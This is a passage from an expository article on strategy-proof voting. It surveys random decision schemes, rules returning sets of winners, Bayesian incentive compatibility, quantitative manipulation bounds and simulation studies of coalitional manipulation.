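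Residents choosing a site for a rubbish tip along a street may have single-dipped preferences, meaning each has a worst point and prefers sites further from it. Each resident's favourite site is then one end of the street or the other, and a majority vote between the two ends is strategy-proof. But some residents might want a football ground nearby while others want it as far away as possible. Panda and colleagues show that if each voter's preferences may be either single-peaked or single-dipped along the same line, a strategy-proof rule that respects unanimity must be dictatorial. Either restriction alone allows a non-dictatorial rule, but a town can't rely on either if it can't tell which kind of preference each resident has. Nobody has yet found a condition that identifies every set of preference orderings for which such a rule must be dictatorial.

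## Chance, ties and several winners

Gibbard's 1973 theorem and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem both assume that each combination of ballots produces exactly one outcome, without chance. Suppose instead that officials draw one ballot at random from a hat containing all of them and elect the candidate ranked first on it. Every candidate can win, and no voter can force a result. Yet nobody has a reason to lie, because a voter's ballot matters only if officials draw it, and in that case she does best if she has ranked her favourite first.

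### Comparing lotteries

A lottery gives each alternative a probability of winning. A voter's ranking does not always determine which of two lotteries she prefers. Someone who ranks *a b c* may or may not prefer *b* for certain to an even chance of *a* or *c*. Gibbard therefore assumed in 1977 that voters compare lotteries by expected utility, which weights each alternative's utility by its chance of winning.

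A decision scheme is a function that takes a strict ranking from each voter and returns a lottery. It is strategy-proof if no voter can raise her expected utility by submitting a false ranking, whatever utility function she has that fits her true ranking. Her honest ballot must therefore give her at least as good a chance as any other ballot of electing her first choice, one of her top two, one of her top three and so on. If a false ranking gave her a better chance of electing one of her top two, for instance, she would gain by submitting it if she valued those two almost equally and the rest at almost nothing.

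Besides the drawn ballot, Gibbard describes a scheme in which officials draw two alternatives at random and choose the one that a majority of voters ranked higher on their submitted ballots. A false ranking can affect the result only if it reverses the two alternatives drawn, and then it can only help the one the voter likes less. Gibbard also quotes the economist Richard Zeckhauser's suggestion of giving each voter several tickets for her first choice, fewer for her second and so on, and then drawing one ticket.

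The table applies these schemes to Gibbard's Borda example, in which one voter ranks *x y z w* and two rank *w x y z*. In the last row, each voter gets 4 tickets for their first choice, 3 for their second, 2 for their third and 1 for their fourth.

| Scheme | *x* | *w* | *y* | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn ballot | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority vote on a random pair | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0 |
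| Drawn ticket | 10/30 | 9/30 | 7/30 | 4/30 |

Under the Borda count, a voter with the ranking *w x y z* could elect *w* by submitting *w y z x*. With tickets, the same lie lowers the chance of *x* by 2/30 and raises the chances of *y* and *z* by 1/30 each. She prefers *x* to both, so the lie hurts her.

### Gibbard's 1977 theorem

Gibbard calls a scheme unilateral if only one voter's ballot can affect the lottery, and duple if only two fixed alternatives can ever win. The 1977 theorem states that every strategy-proof decision scheme is a probability mixture of schemes that are each unilateral or duple. Officials could therefore produce the same lottery by drawing one of these simpler schemes at random, with fixed probabilities, and applying it to the ballots.

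The drawn ballot is a mixture of unilateral schemes, one for each voter, and the vote on a random pair is a mixture of duple schemes, one for each pair. Not every such mixture is strategy-proof, since a unilateral scheme might elect whatever its one voter ranks last. Gibbard also shows that a scheme is strategy-proof if and only if swapping two adjacent alternatives on a ballot never changes any other alternative's chance of winning and never lowers the chance of the one that moves up.

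The proof examines such swaps. When a voter moves *y* above its neighbour *x*, some probability moves from *x* to *y*. Gibbard shows that this amount is the sum of two terms, one that depends only on how the voters order *x* and *y* and one that depends only on this voter's ballot. Collecting the single-ballot terms gives a unilateral scheme for each voter, and what remains can be divided into duple schemes for the various pairs.

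The theorem gives a new proof of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. If a scheme's winner never depends on chance, every scheme in the mixture must elect that same winner for any given set of ballots. The whole scheme is then unilateral or duple, so it has a dictator or at most two possible winners.

A further result, which Gibbard credits to Hugo Sonnenschein, applies when there are three or more alternatives. If a strategy-proof scheme never elects an alternative when every voter prefers the same other one, it is a random dictatorship, in which each voter has a fixed probability of being the one whose favourite wins. The mixture cannot contain a duple scheme, because every voter might rank a third alternative above both members of the pair. Each unilateral scheme in the mixture must elect its one voter's favourite, because the other voters, whose ballots it ignores, might have the same favourite.

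The vote on a random pair fails this test in the example above. All three voters prefer *x* to *y*, but the vote elects *y* with probability 1/6, which happens when officials draw *y* and *z*.

### How much chance is too much

A random dictatorship that treats voters alike must give each of them the same chance of being drawn. Lederer (2025) notes in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* that the ordinary drawn ballot is therefore the only strategy-proof decision scheme that treats voters alike and always elects a unanimous favourite.

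Gibbard objects that rules of this kind leave too much to chance. If 999,999 voters rank a candidate last and one voter ranks the same candidate first, that candidate can still win if the one voter's ballot is drawn. In his 1977 article, Gibbard calls all mixtures of unilateral and duple schemes "grossly defective as a way of making community decisions". Barberà (1977), in *The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance*, proved that any scheme that satisfies a unanimity condition and doesn't leave "too much" to chance is either manipulable or dictatorial.

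Choosing the winner from a randomly drawn ballot can also rule out a compromise. Dutta, Peters and Sen (2007), in *Strategy-proof cardinal decision schemes*, imagine 1,000 voters who each have a different favourite but all have the same second choice. That second choice has no chance of winning because no ballot ranks it first, although it may be the obvious one to pick.

Suppose one of two voters has utilities 1, 0.6 and 0 for *x*, *y* and *z*, and the other has 0, 0.6 and 1. Drawing one ballot at random gives each an expected utility of 0.5, so both would prefer *y* for certain. Gibbard proved that with three or more alternatives, any strategy-proof decision scheme that never selects a lottery when every voter would prefer another has a single dictator.

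### Ballots with ties

The 1977 theorem assumes strict rankings, and Gibbard shows that it fails when voters may rank alternatives as equal. For example, in a serial dictatorship a second voter chooses among the dictator's tied favourites, so the rule is not unilateral. It is not duple either, and it can't be a mixture of unilateral and duple schemes because it doesn't use chance. But on profiles without ties, any strategy-proof scheme that allows ties still coincides with some mixture of unilateral and duple schemes. Gibbard concludes that allowing ties doesn't remove the defects, because the scheme still chooses badly whenever nobody is indifferent.

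Ties also complicate the drawn ballot. If the first ballot drawn has several favourites tied at the top, officials can draw a second ballot to choose among them, then a third if necessary. This method is strategy-proof, but it can produce a lottery that every voter finds worse than some other lottery, whatever their utilities. The following example has four voters, with brackets marking ties.

| Voter | Ranking |
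|---|---|
| 1 | (*a c*) *b d* |
| 2 | (*b d*) *a c* |
| 3 | *a d* (*b c*) |
| 4 | *b c* (*a d*) |

If officials draw voter 1 first, *a* and *c* remain. Voters 2 and 3 then choose *a*, and voter 4 chooses *c*. Working through the other cases in the same way shows that *a* and *b* each win with probability 5/12, and *c* and *d* each win with probability 1/12. All four voters would be better off with an even chance of *a* or *b*. Voter 1, for example, would have the same chance of getting a favourite and no risk of getting *d*.

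When voters rank the candidates without ties, electing the top choice on a randomly drawn ballot never produces a lottery that is worse for everyone than some other lottery, whatever utilities lie behind their rankings. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) shows that no extension of this rule to rankings with ties is both efficient in this sense and strategy-proof.

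### Other ballots and the strength of preferences

In 1978 Gibbard extended the result to game forms that return lotteries, with finite numbers of players, strategies and alternatives. Such a game form is straightforward if every player has a dominant strategy for every utility function, not just for every ordering. Gibbard proved that if we keep enough of each player's strategies in a straightforward game form to include a dominant one for every utility function, the game form restricted to those strategies is a mixture of unilateral and duple game forms.

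The restriction to those strategies is necessary. In the earlier example, participant 1 may name the outcome or pass. Both participants have dominant strategies, but the game form is not unilateral, because participant 2's choice wins when participant 1 passes. It becomes unilateral if we remove the option of passing, which participant 1 never needs.

The 1978 theorem allows strength of preference to affect the result, which is impossible without chance unless voters are indifferent between some alternatives. Suppose officials draw a voter at random and let her choose between *b* for certain and an even chance of *a* or *c*. If her utility is 1 for *a* and 0 for *c*, the gamble is worth 0.5 to her. A voter who values *b* at 0.6 chooses *b*, and one who values it at 0.4 chooses the gamble, although both rank *a* first, *b* second and *c* third.

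Voters could mark their choice on a ballot beforehand, or report their utilities and let officials choose for them. Either way, voters do best to be honest, since the drawn voter gets whichever option she prefers and nobody else affects the result. But this rule can fail to elect a unanimous favourite. If every voter ranks *a* first and values *b* at 0.4, *c* still wins half the time.

Aanund Hylland proved in 1980 that no strategy-proof rule can use the strength of preferences without this defect. His paper remained unpublished, but Dutta and colleagues give a new proof. It covers rules that take a utility function from each voter and return a lottery over three or more alternatives. If each voter has a single favourite, the rules that are strategy-proof and always elect a unanimous favourite are exactly the random dictatorships. A random dictatorship uses only each voter's first choice,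 so it ignores how strong the preferences are.

Hylland concludes that when voters may have several favourites, the rule must be a weak random dictatorship. Each voter still controls a fixed share of the probability, but the rule can divide her share among her favourites. Dutta and colleagues add that not every weak random dictatorship is strategy-proof.

Their proof uses voters whose second choice is almost as good as their first. Suppose there are two voters. Voter 1's favourite is *a*, and voter 2's utilities are 1 for *b* and 0.999 for *a*. If voter 2 claimed *a* as her favourite, *a* would certainly win. Her honest report must therefore give her an expected utility of at least 0.999, so alternatives she values much less can have almost no probability of winning. Similar comparisons determine how the two voters divide the probability and show that only their favourites can win.

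Dutta and colleagues also show that the result depends on such voters. Suppose two voters choose among three candidates, and neither ever values a second choice above 0.75 on a scale where the favourite gets 1 and the last choice 0. If both have the same favourite, that candidate wins. If their favourites differ, each favourite wins with probability 0.5, unless both voters rank the remaining candidate second and value that candidate at 0.5 or more. In that case, the remaining candidate wins with probability 0.2 and each favourite with probability 0.4.

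A voter who values the compromise at 0.7 gets 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.54 from this lottery, more than the 0.5 she would get from an even chance between the favourites. A voter who values the compromise below 0.5 would lose by exaggerating how much she likes it.

To see where the limit of 0.75 applies, suppose voter 2 ranks *b c a* and values *c* at 0.5 or more, while voter 1 has utilities 1 for *c*, *u* for *a* and 0 for *b*. If voter 1 is honest, *c* and *b* each win with probability 0.5, so her expected utility is 0.5. If she pretends that *a* is her favourite and *c* a good second choice, her expected utility is 0.4*u* + 0.2, which is more than 0.5 only if *u* exceeds 0.75. As the smallest permitted difference in utility shrinks towards zero, any convergent sequence of strategy-proof rules that respect unanimity approaches a random dictatorship.

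Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2018), in *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting*, measure how much a strategy-proof rule can gain from using voters' utilities. They give every voter's favourite a utility of 1 and her last choice 0, and compare the expected total utility under a rule with the highest total any candidate could provide. With three candidates and many voters, electing the first choice on a randomly drawn ballot guarantees only about half of that highest total. The best strategy-proof rule that uses only rankings guarantees between 0.616 and 0.641 of it, while a rule that also uses the utilities on one drawn ballot guarantees more than 0.660. No strategy-proof rule can guarantee 0.94 of the highest total.

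These figures suggest that strategy-proof rules can do somewhat better by using strength of preference, but still perform substantially worse than rules without that constraint. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen point out that Gibbard's 1978 proof requires finite sets of strategies, so it doesn't apply when voters can report any utility function. They describe a full characterisation of strategy-proof rules for that case as an open problem.

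### Protecting only some voters

Lederer studies which schemes are possible when they must be strategy-proof only for voters whose utilities belong to a given set. One scheme in the article elects a candidate with certainty if all but at most *k* voters rank that candidate first. Otherwise, it draws a ballot at random and elects that ballot's first choice.

Suppose there are ten voters and *k* = 1. Eight rank *b* first, one ranks *c* first and the last voter ranks *a b c*. If she is honest, *a* and *c* each have a 10% chance, and *b* has 80%. If she ranks *b* first instead, *b* has nine first places and wins for certain. She thereby gives up a 10% chance of *a* to avoid a 10% chance of *c*, which is worthwhile if *b* is closer in utility to *a* than to *c*. In general, the scheme is strategy-proof for voters whose utilities satisfy

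*u*₁ − *u*₂ ≥ *k*(*u*₂ − *u*ₘ),

where *u*₁, *u*₂ and *u*ₘ are the voter's utilities for her first, second and last choices. The larger the minority that the scheme overrides, the more strongly voters must prefer their favourites.

If voters may instead be almost indifferent between their top two choices, little improvement on the drawn ballot is possible. The drawn ballot elects a candidate with ℓ of the *n* first places with probability ℓ/*n*. Suppose the set includes utility functions for which the gap between the first and second choices is at most ε/2 times the gap between the second and third. Then no scheme that is strategy-proof for the set and never elects a candidate whom everyone ranks below another can guarantee a candidate with ℓ first places a probability above ℓ/*n* + ε.

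Lederer also considers schemes that are certain to elect a candidate who would beat every other in a two-way majority vote, whenever there is one. With four or more candidates, no such scheme is strategy-proof, even if only one utility function is allowed for each ranking. With three, such a scheme is strategy-proof if every voter values her second choice exactly halfway between the other two and the scheme gives all three candidates equal chances when none beats both of the others. Because this result depends on such exact utilities, it offers little protection in practice.

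### Breaking ties

Ordinary voting rules often produce ties, and how officials break them determines which theorem applies. If a tie goes to whichever tied candidate comes first on a fixed list, there is always a single winner, and the 1973 theorems apply.

If officials break ties by lot, the outcome is a lottery, and the 1977 theorem applies if the ballots are rankings. Take plurality with three voters and at least three candidates. It never elects a candidate whom every voter ranks below the same rival, so if it were strategy-proof, it would have to be a random dictatorship. But any two voters can elect a candidate for certain by agreeing on a favourite, so the third voter's probability of being dictator would have to be zero. The same argument applies to each voter, but the three probabilities must add up to 1, so plurality with random tie-breaking is manipulable.

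If a chair chooses how to break ties, we can count the chair as a participant, and Gibbard's theorem about game forms then applies. The voters may still disagree about what the chair will do. Duggan and Schwartz (2000), in *Strategic manipulability without resoluteness or shared beliefs*, give the example of the 1824 US presidential election. The House of Representatives had to decide that election, and the result surprised some voters more than others.

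Duggan and Schwartz see two problems with adding a tie-breaking rule to a voting method. The rule may be arbitrary, and a voter who can't predict how it will work may not know that she could gain by lying. Endriss adds that no natural voting method avoids ties without such a rule. If two voters rank two candidates in opposite orders, for example, choosing a single winner favours one voter or one candidate.

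### Rules that return a set of winners

A rule can instead take strict rankings and return a set of one or more winners, leaving the final choice open. A voter's ranking of candidates does not determine how the voter compares sets of them. An optimist compares two sets by the best candidate in each, and a pessimist compares them by the worst.

The Duggan–Schwartz theorem, in the form Endriss takes from Alan Taylor, covers rules for three or more alternatives under which each alternative is the only winner in some profile. If neither an optimist nor a pessimist can ever gain by lying under such a rule, it has a weak dictator, a voter whose favourite is always among the winners. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem follows because, when a rule always returns one winner, optimists and pessimists agree and a weak dictator is an ordinary dictator.

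One rule for three candidates elects whoever would beat both others in two-way majority votes, and declares a three-way tie if no one would. Suppose two of three voters submit *y z x* and *z x y*. The table shows two rankings that would give the third voter a reason to lie.

| Her true ranking | Honest result | False ballot | New result | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x z y* | *z* | *x y z* | *x*, *y* and *z* tie | an optimist |
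| *x y z* | *x*, *y* and *z* tie | *y x z* | *y* | a pessimist |

In the first row, the optimist trades her second choice for a tie that includes her favourite. In the second, the pessimist gives up the chance of her favourite winning to avoid a tie that includes her last choice.

The theorem doesn't require anyone to be an extreme optimist or pessimist. Duggan and Schwartz assume a voter gives every tied candidate some positive probability of winning and compares results by expected utility. They count a lie as manipulation if, whatever these probabilities are, some utility function that fits her true ranking makes the lie worthwhile. They prove that a lie meets this condition exactly when an optimist or a pessimist would gain from it.

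In the second row, for example, suppose the voter's utilities for *x*, *y* and *z* are 1, 0.95 and 0, and she thinks *z* has a 10% chance of winning the tie. The tie is worth at most 0.9 to her, because *x* and *y* together have a 90% chance and neither is worth more than 1. She therefore prefers *y* for certain. If she thinks *z*'s chance is only 1%, she would still lie if she valued *y* at more than 0.99.

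The utility function that makes the lie worthwhile may depend on what the voter believes about ties. Duggan and Schwartz acknowledge that this matters. If a single utility function had to make the lie worthwhile for all possible beliefs, the majority rule in the table would satisfy all their conditions with three voters and three candidates. The theorem therefore shows that somebody with suitable preferences could gain, not that a particular voter would gain however ties are broken.

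Duggan and Schwartz's own version requires only that each alternative can be among the winners. But it does not allow a tie when all voters submit the same ranking, or when all but one do and the remaining voter's ranking differs only by swapping the top two. Under these conditions, a rule that nobody can manipulate has a full dictator, whose favourite always wins alone.

Some limit on ties is necessary. Suppose a rule declares a tie among all the candidates whom at least one voter ranks first. An optimist can't gain by lying, because her favourite is already among the winners. A pessimist can't gain either, because she can't remove the other voters' favourites. Every voter is a weak dictator, but in a large election nearly every candidate would be among the winners. Choosing one of the winners by drawing a ballot at random turns this rule into a random dictatorship.

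A rule can also use a lottery to decide which set of candidates wins. *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (2026) extends Gibbard's result on random dictatorship to such rules. It assumes that voters judge a set by their expected utility given that the final winner comes from it. On the domain of preferences it considers, a rule is strategy-proof and respects unanimity if and only if it is a random dictatorship.

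## Voters' beliefs and how often strategy pays

A dominant strategy has to be best against every combination of ballots the others could cast, including combinations nobody expects, so one exception is enough for a method to fail. Dowding and van Hees (2006) point out in *In Praise of Manipulation* that a successful manipulator normally has to know her own preferences, everyone else's and how the voting method works. Few voters in a large election know all this. Honesty might therefore still be best on average, and opportunities to gain by lying might be rare.

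### Honesty that is best on average

A rule is Bayesian incentive compatible if each voter does best on average by reporting honestly, given her beliefs about the others' preferences and assuming that the others report honestly too. In 1988, d'Aspremont and Peleg introduced an ordinal version for ranked rules, which requires this for every utility function that fits the voter's ranking. Gibbard had already required honesty to be best for every such utility function when he studied rules that use chance.

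In the earlier plurality election with three voters and alphabetical tie-breaking, a voter who prefers *c* to *b* to *a* has no dominant strategy. Suppose she thinks each of the other two voters is equally likely to vote for *a*, *b* or *c*.

| Her vote | Chance that *c* wins | Chance that *b* wins | Chance that *a* wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c* | 5/9 | 1/9 | 3/9 |
| *b* | 1/9 | 5/9 | 3/9 |
| *a* | 1/9 | 1/9 | 7/9 |

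Voting for *b* protects her against *a* no better than voting for *c*, so she should vote for her favourite. The same reasoning applies to a voter who prefers *b* to *c* to *a*, and voters with the other four strict orderings have a dominant strategy. Plurality therefore satisfies the ordinal version under these beliefs.

Dipjyoti Majumdar and Arunava Sen proved in 2004 that many rules behave this way, as Mishra (2014) recounts in *A Foundation for Dominant Strategy Voting Mechanisms*. Suppose voters believe that the others' rankings are independent and that every ranking is equally likely. Then any rule satisfies the ordinal version if it treats the candidates alike and has elementary monotonicity, which means that a winner who moves up one place on a ballot still wins.

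But this depends on the beliefs being exactly uniform. Suppose the voter in the example thinks that each of the others votes for *b* with probability 0.4 and for *a* or *c* with probability 0.3 each. Then *a* has a 33% chance of winning if she votes for *c*, but only a 27% chance if she votes for *b*. If *c* is worth 1 to her and *a* is worth 0, she does better to vote for *b* when *b* is worth more than 0.875. If *c* were slightly more popular than *b* instead, some voters who rank *b c a* would have the same reason to vote for *c*.

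Majumdar and Sen call independent beliefs generic if they lack such coincidences, meaning that no voter assigns the same total probability to two different sets of ballots that the others might cast. Almost all independent beliefs are generic, in the sense that the exceptions have measure zero. Suppose there are at least three alternatives, voters may hold any strict ranking, and a rule always elects a unanimous favourite. Majumdar and Sen showed that if the rule satisfies the ordinal version for even one generic set of beliefs, it has a dictator.

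Mishra assumes elementary monotonicity instead of unanimity and proves that, under generic independent beliefs, any rule satisfying the ordinal version is fully strategy-proof. This holds for any number of alternatives, and also when preferences are single-peaked.

To see why, suppose a voter's ranking places *a* directly above *b*, and she considers swapping the two. Honesty must be best on average both for a voter with the original ranking and for one with the swapped ranking. The swap therefore cannot change the chance that any third alternative *c* wins, because both voters would want to move that chance in the same direction. With generic beliefs, *c* must then win against exactly the same ballots from the other voters before and after the swap. So the swap can only change the winner from *a* to *b* or from *b* to *a*. Elementary monotonicity rules out a change from *b* to *a*, because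 the swap moves *b* up. The voter prefers *a* to *b*, so she never gains. With the kinds of preferences Mishra considers, if nobody can gain by swapping two neighbouring alternatives, nobody can gain by a bigger lie either.

Mishra gives an example of a rule that lacks elementary monotonicity. Three voters choose between *a* and *b*. A unanimous choice wins, but otherwise the outcome with *fewer* votes wins. Suppose the voters prefer *a* with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. If the first voter prefers *a*, voting honestly gives it a 54% chance of winning and lying gives it 46%. Honesty is also best on average for the other two. But if the first voter knew that the others had split, she could elect *a* only by voting for *b*.

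### Beliefs about large electorates

Generic beliefs require a voter to expect something different of each other voter. In a large election, a voter is more likely to treat the others' rankings as independent draws from a single distribution.

*Stronger Impossibility Results for Strategy-Proof Voting with i.i.d. Beliefs* (Leung, Lui and Pass, 2018) builds on a theorem that Andrew McLennan proved in 2011 about voters who believe that the others' preferences are drawn independently from the same distribution. McLennan's theorem covers rules for three or more candidates that treat voters alike and may use chance. If honesty is best on average under every belief of this kind, and the rule never elects a candidate whom everyone ranks below the same other candidate, then the rule must elect the first choice on a randomly drawn ballot.

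Leung and colleagues weaken the second condition. They require only that, for each candidate, there is at least one profile in which every voter ranks that candidate first and the candidate wins with probability at least 1 − ε. Even then, each candidate's chance of winning differs by at most a constant multiple of ε from what it would be if the drawn ballot decided the winner.

These results require honesty to be best under every such belief, even one that puts two candidates a tiny fraction of a percentage point apart. In *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (2018), Leung, Lui and Pass suppose instead that voters think in round numbers, with every probability a multiple of some step such as 0.01.

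Even then, a voter can gain by lying under plurality. Suppose she ranks *c a b* and thinks each other voter is equally likely to rank *a b c* or *b a c*. She expects *c* to lose and can gain by voting for *a*, because her vote could break a tie between *a* and *b*. Her expected gain shrinks only in proportion to 1/√*n* as the number of voters *n* grows.

Leung and colleagues therefore change the rule. A candidate who leads by roughly √*n* first places wins. Otherwise, every candidate too far behind the leader drops out, and officials recount the first choices among those who remain. They repeat this until there is a clear winner. If nobody else drops out before then, they use ordinary plurality. In the example, *c* almost certainly drops out however this voter votes, and her honest ballot then counts for *a*.

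With a million voters and steps of 0.01, a voter expects any two candidates' totals to be either equal or at least about 10,000 votes apart, while the margin is only about 1,000. She can be almost certain who will drop out, and the chance that her ballot will change this shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. To remove the remaining incentive to lie, Leung and colleagues add a tiny probability of using a second rule instead, under which every lie makes the liar worse off. The combined method also has an exponentially small chance of electing a candidate whom everyone ranks below another.

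Coarse beliefs are a reasonable description of how people think about elections, but the guarantee requires more voters when the steps are smaller. If the voters in this example thought in steps of 0.001, two candidates' expected totals could differ by as little as about 1,000 votes, which is no more than the margin.

### Using strength of preference

Strategy-proof rules that don't use chance must largely ignore strength of preference, but the Bayesian standard is less strict. In *Ordinal versus Cardinal Voting Rules*, Kim (2013) proves that at least one Bayesian incentive compatible cardinal rule gives voters a higher total expected utility than any ordinal rule. The theorem assumes at least three alternatives and at least five voters, whose preferences are independent and follow the same distribution. It also assumes that no alternative is expected to be more popular than another, and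 that each voter's utility is 1 for their favourite and 0 for their last choice.

Kim illustrates the idea with two voters and three alternatives, where a second choice is equally likely to be worth any amount between 0 and 1. The best ordinal rule is then a Borda count with scores of 1, ½ and 0 and random tie-breaking, which gives a total expected utility of 1.583. Under Kim's rule, voters also report whether their second choice is worth at least 0.707 to them. If so, it gets 0.854 points, and otherwise 0.354. These scores are the average values of second choices in the two groups. The total expected utility rises to 1.625.

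Suppose voter 1 ranks *a b c*. If voter 2 ranks *c b a*, voter 1 can make the compromise *b* win by answering yes. If voter 2 ranks *b a c*, answering yes makes voter 1's favourite less likely to win. Voter 1 does not know voter 2's ranking, and her expected gain and loss from answering yes are equal when *b* is worth 1/√2 (about 0.707), so an honest answer is best on average.

Answering honestly is not a dominant strategy, though. Suppose voter 1 values *b* at 0.6 and knows that voter 2 ranks *c b a* and will answer no. An honest no gives her an even chance of *a* or *c*, which is worth 0.5 to her, while a dishonest yes elects *b*, which is worth 0.6.

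Kikuchi and Koriyama (2023) prove a limit on such improvements in *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility*. They call a rule ex ante Pareto efficient if no other rule would raise one participant's expected payoff without lowering another's, judged before anyone knows their own preferences. They prove that only dictatorial rules are both efficient in this sense and Bayesian incentive compatible. The theorem covers two or more participants and two or more alternatives, and preferences may be correlated. It assumes that payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and that their joint distribution has a density and excludes no region of possible payoffs.

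An efficient rule must maximise a weighted sum of the participants' payoffs. Unless one person has all the weight, someone with at most half the weight has a reason to exaggerate. For example, suppose three voters have equal weights. Voters 1 and 2 value *a* at 0.6 and *b* at 0.5, while voter 3 values *a* at 0 and *b* at 1. If everyone is honest, *b* wins by 2.0 to 1.2. If voter 1 instead reports 1 for *a* and 0 for *b*, *a* wins by 1.6 to 1.5. A majority vote would give nobody a reason to lie, but it would elect *a* even though voter 3 cares far more about the outcome than the others do, so it is not efficient.

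This is consistent with Kim's theorem. Kim's rule does better than every ordinal rule, but it is not efficient among all rules, because it records only whether a second choice is worth more or less than a threshold. Kim's theorem is also consistent with that of Majumdar and Sen, who consider rules that use only rankings and assume generic beliefs. Kim assumes that all rankings are equally likely, which generic beliefs exclude. Kim's assumption is hard to defend for most elections, where voters know that some candidates are more popular than others. Kim's article shows that in the two-voter example, even the Borda count stops being incentive compatible if two of the three alternatives are much more popular than the third.

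### How often a random lie succeeds

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem guarantees only that there is at least one profile in which a voter can gain by lying. With a thousand voters and three candidates there are 6¹⁰⁰⁰ strict profiles, so a single profile of this kind might not matter much.

In *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011) show that no reasonable rule confines the problem to a negligible share of profiles. They assume that all profiles of strict rankings are equally likely. For each voter *i*, let *M*ᵢ be the probability that the voter gains by replacing her ranking with a randomly chosen one. Suppose that one would have to change the winner in at least a share ε of profiles to turn the rule into a dictatorship or a rule with only two possible winners. Then

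*M*₁ + *M*₂ + … + *M*ₙ ≥ *C*ε⁶

for some positive constant *C* that does not depend on the rule or the number of voters. If the rule treats the three alternatives alike, the bound improves to *C*′ε². For a fixed ε, a random lie by a randomly chosen voter therefore succeeds with a probability that falls no faster than 1/*n*.

Like Gibbard's proof, this one uses Arrow's theorem, but it allows for small errors. If lying rarely helps voters, the choice between two alternatives depends little on where voters rank the third. One can then construct a method of comparing pairs that satisfies independence and rarely produces a cycle. Quantitative versions of Arrow's theorem imply that such a method is close to a dictatorship or to a method that always ranks one particular alternative at the top or bottom.

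Two later results cover more alternatives. In *The Geometry of Manipulation*, Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009) consider rules that treat *m* ≥ 4 alternatives alike and differ from every dictatorship in at least a share ε of profiles. They prove that some voter can manipulate a random profile with probability at least

10⁻⁴ε²*n*⁻³*m*⁻³⁰.

*A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (2011) drops the requirement that the rule treat alternatives alike and allows any *m* ≥ 3. Here ε is the distance from the nearest rule that nobody can manipulate, and the bound is

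ε¹⁵ / (10³⁹*n*⁶⁷*m*¹⁶⁶).

These bounds are far too small to serve as estimates. With 1,000 voters, four alternatives and ε = 0.1, the first is about 10⁻³³ and the second about 10⁻³⁵⁵. They matter because they shrink only as a power of the number of voters and alternatives, not exponentially. For an actual rule, the figure can be much higher. Friedgut and colleagues note that under plurality, the share of profiles that any given voter can manipulate is at most of order 1/√*n*.

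Random rankings also describe real electorates poorly, since some candidates are usually more popular than others. No theorem of this kind could hold for every distribution of preferences, because under some distributions no voter ever has a reason to lie.

### Coalitions in real and simulated elections

A single voter rarely decides a large election, so most comparisons of voting methods are based on the number of profiles in which a coalition could gain by changing its members' ballots while everyone else votes honestly.

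In *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*, Durand (2025) uses a simple model in which one candidate tends to be stronger than the others. Each voter has a particular ranking with probability θ and a completely random ranking otherwise. As the electorate grows, the chance that a coalition can manipulate the election approaches 1 if θ is below a threshold and 0 if θ is above it.

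With four candidates, the threshold for θ under plurality is 0.2. At that value, the strongest candidate has 0.2 + 0.8/4 = 40% of the first places, and 0.8/2 = 40% of voters prefer any given rival to that candidate. When θ is larger, the rival has too few supporters to win even if they all vote for the rival. The threshold falls to about 0.06 if the top two candidates go into a runoff. For instant-runoff voting, it is zero for any number of candidates.

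Durand explains this with what he calls a Super Condorcet Winner, a candidate *c* who has more than an average share of first choices whichever other candidates drop out. That means more than a third of voters when three candidates remain, and more than half when two remain. Suppose a coalition wants to elect *d* instead. While *d* remains, every voter whose first remaining choice is *c* prefers *c* to *d* and so is not in the coalition. These voters keep *c* above the average in every round, so *c* is never last and wins.

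Durand tested the three methods on two collections of preferences, one from US elections and one from Netflix users' ratings. In about 96% of the profiles in each collection, no coalition could manipulate instant-runoff voting.

*Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (Durand, 2026) extends the comparison to the other standard ordinal rules. The Netflix collection has 11,215 profiles with between 1,000 and 91,880 voters, and the election data, from the organisation FairVote, has 10,044 profiles with between 1,560 and 299,107 voters. Profiles in both datasets have three to eleven candidates. Durand generated the Netflix profiles from 2,243 original ones and the FairVote profiles from 162, by breaking ties and completing partial rankings at random, so they are not all independent elections.

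In the Netflix data, coalitions could manipulate instant-runoff voting in fewer than 12% of profiles, whatever the number of candidates. Plurality with a runoff is equivalent to instant-runoff voting when there are three candidates, but becomes more vulnerable as candidates are added. With seven or eight candidates, it is manipulable more often than maximin, which elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head result is best. Plurality and the Borda count also compare less favorably with maximin as the number of candidates grows. The FairVote elections were much less manipulable overall, but with five candidates the methods ranked in almost the same order as in the Netflix data.

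These figures count opportunities for strategic voting, not actual instances of it. They also depend on coalition members being able to coordinate and nobody else responding. The comparison leaves out approval, score and STAR voting. The advantage of instant-runoff voting may not hold for every electorate. *New Simulation Results on Coalitional Manipulation* (2014) compared 22 systems and found that instant-runoff voting and its variants were generally the most resistant to manipulation, but apparently not when preferences were single-peaked.

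### Computational difficulty

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick suggested in 1989 that a voting method might be safe in practice if working out a successful lie took too long. They constructed a rule for which this problem is NP-hard, meaning roughly that no known algorithm solves every case quickly as the number of candidates and voters grows. Bartholdi and Orlin proved the same for the single transferable vote, which includes instant-runoff voting. *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions* (Menton and Singh, 2018) surveys voting methods for which finding the winner is quick but manipulation is NP-hard even for a small coalition.

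This is weak protection, because NP-hardness concerns the worst cases and most elections may be easy to manipulate. Friedgut and colleagues add that if the number of candidates is fixed, a single voter who knows the other ballots has only a fixed number of rankings to try (six if there are three candidates). For all but a few per cent of profiles, Durand's software also determined whether a coalition could manipulate the election, even under rules for which finding the winner can itself be NP-hard.

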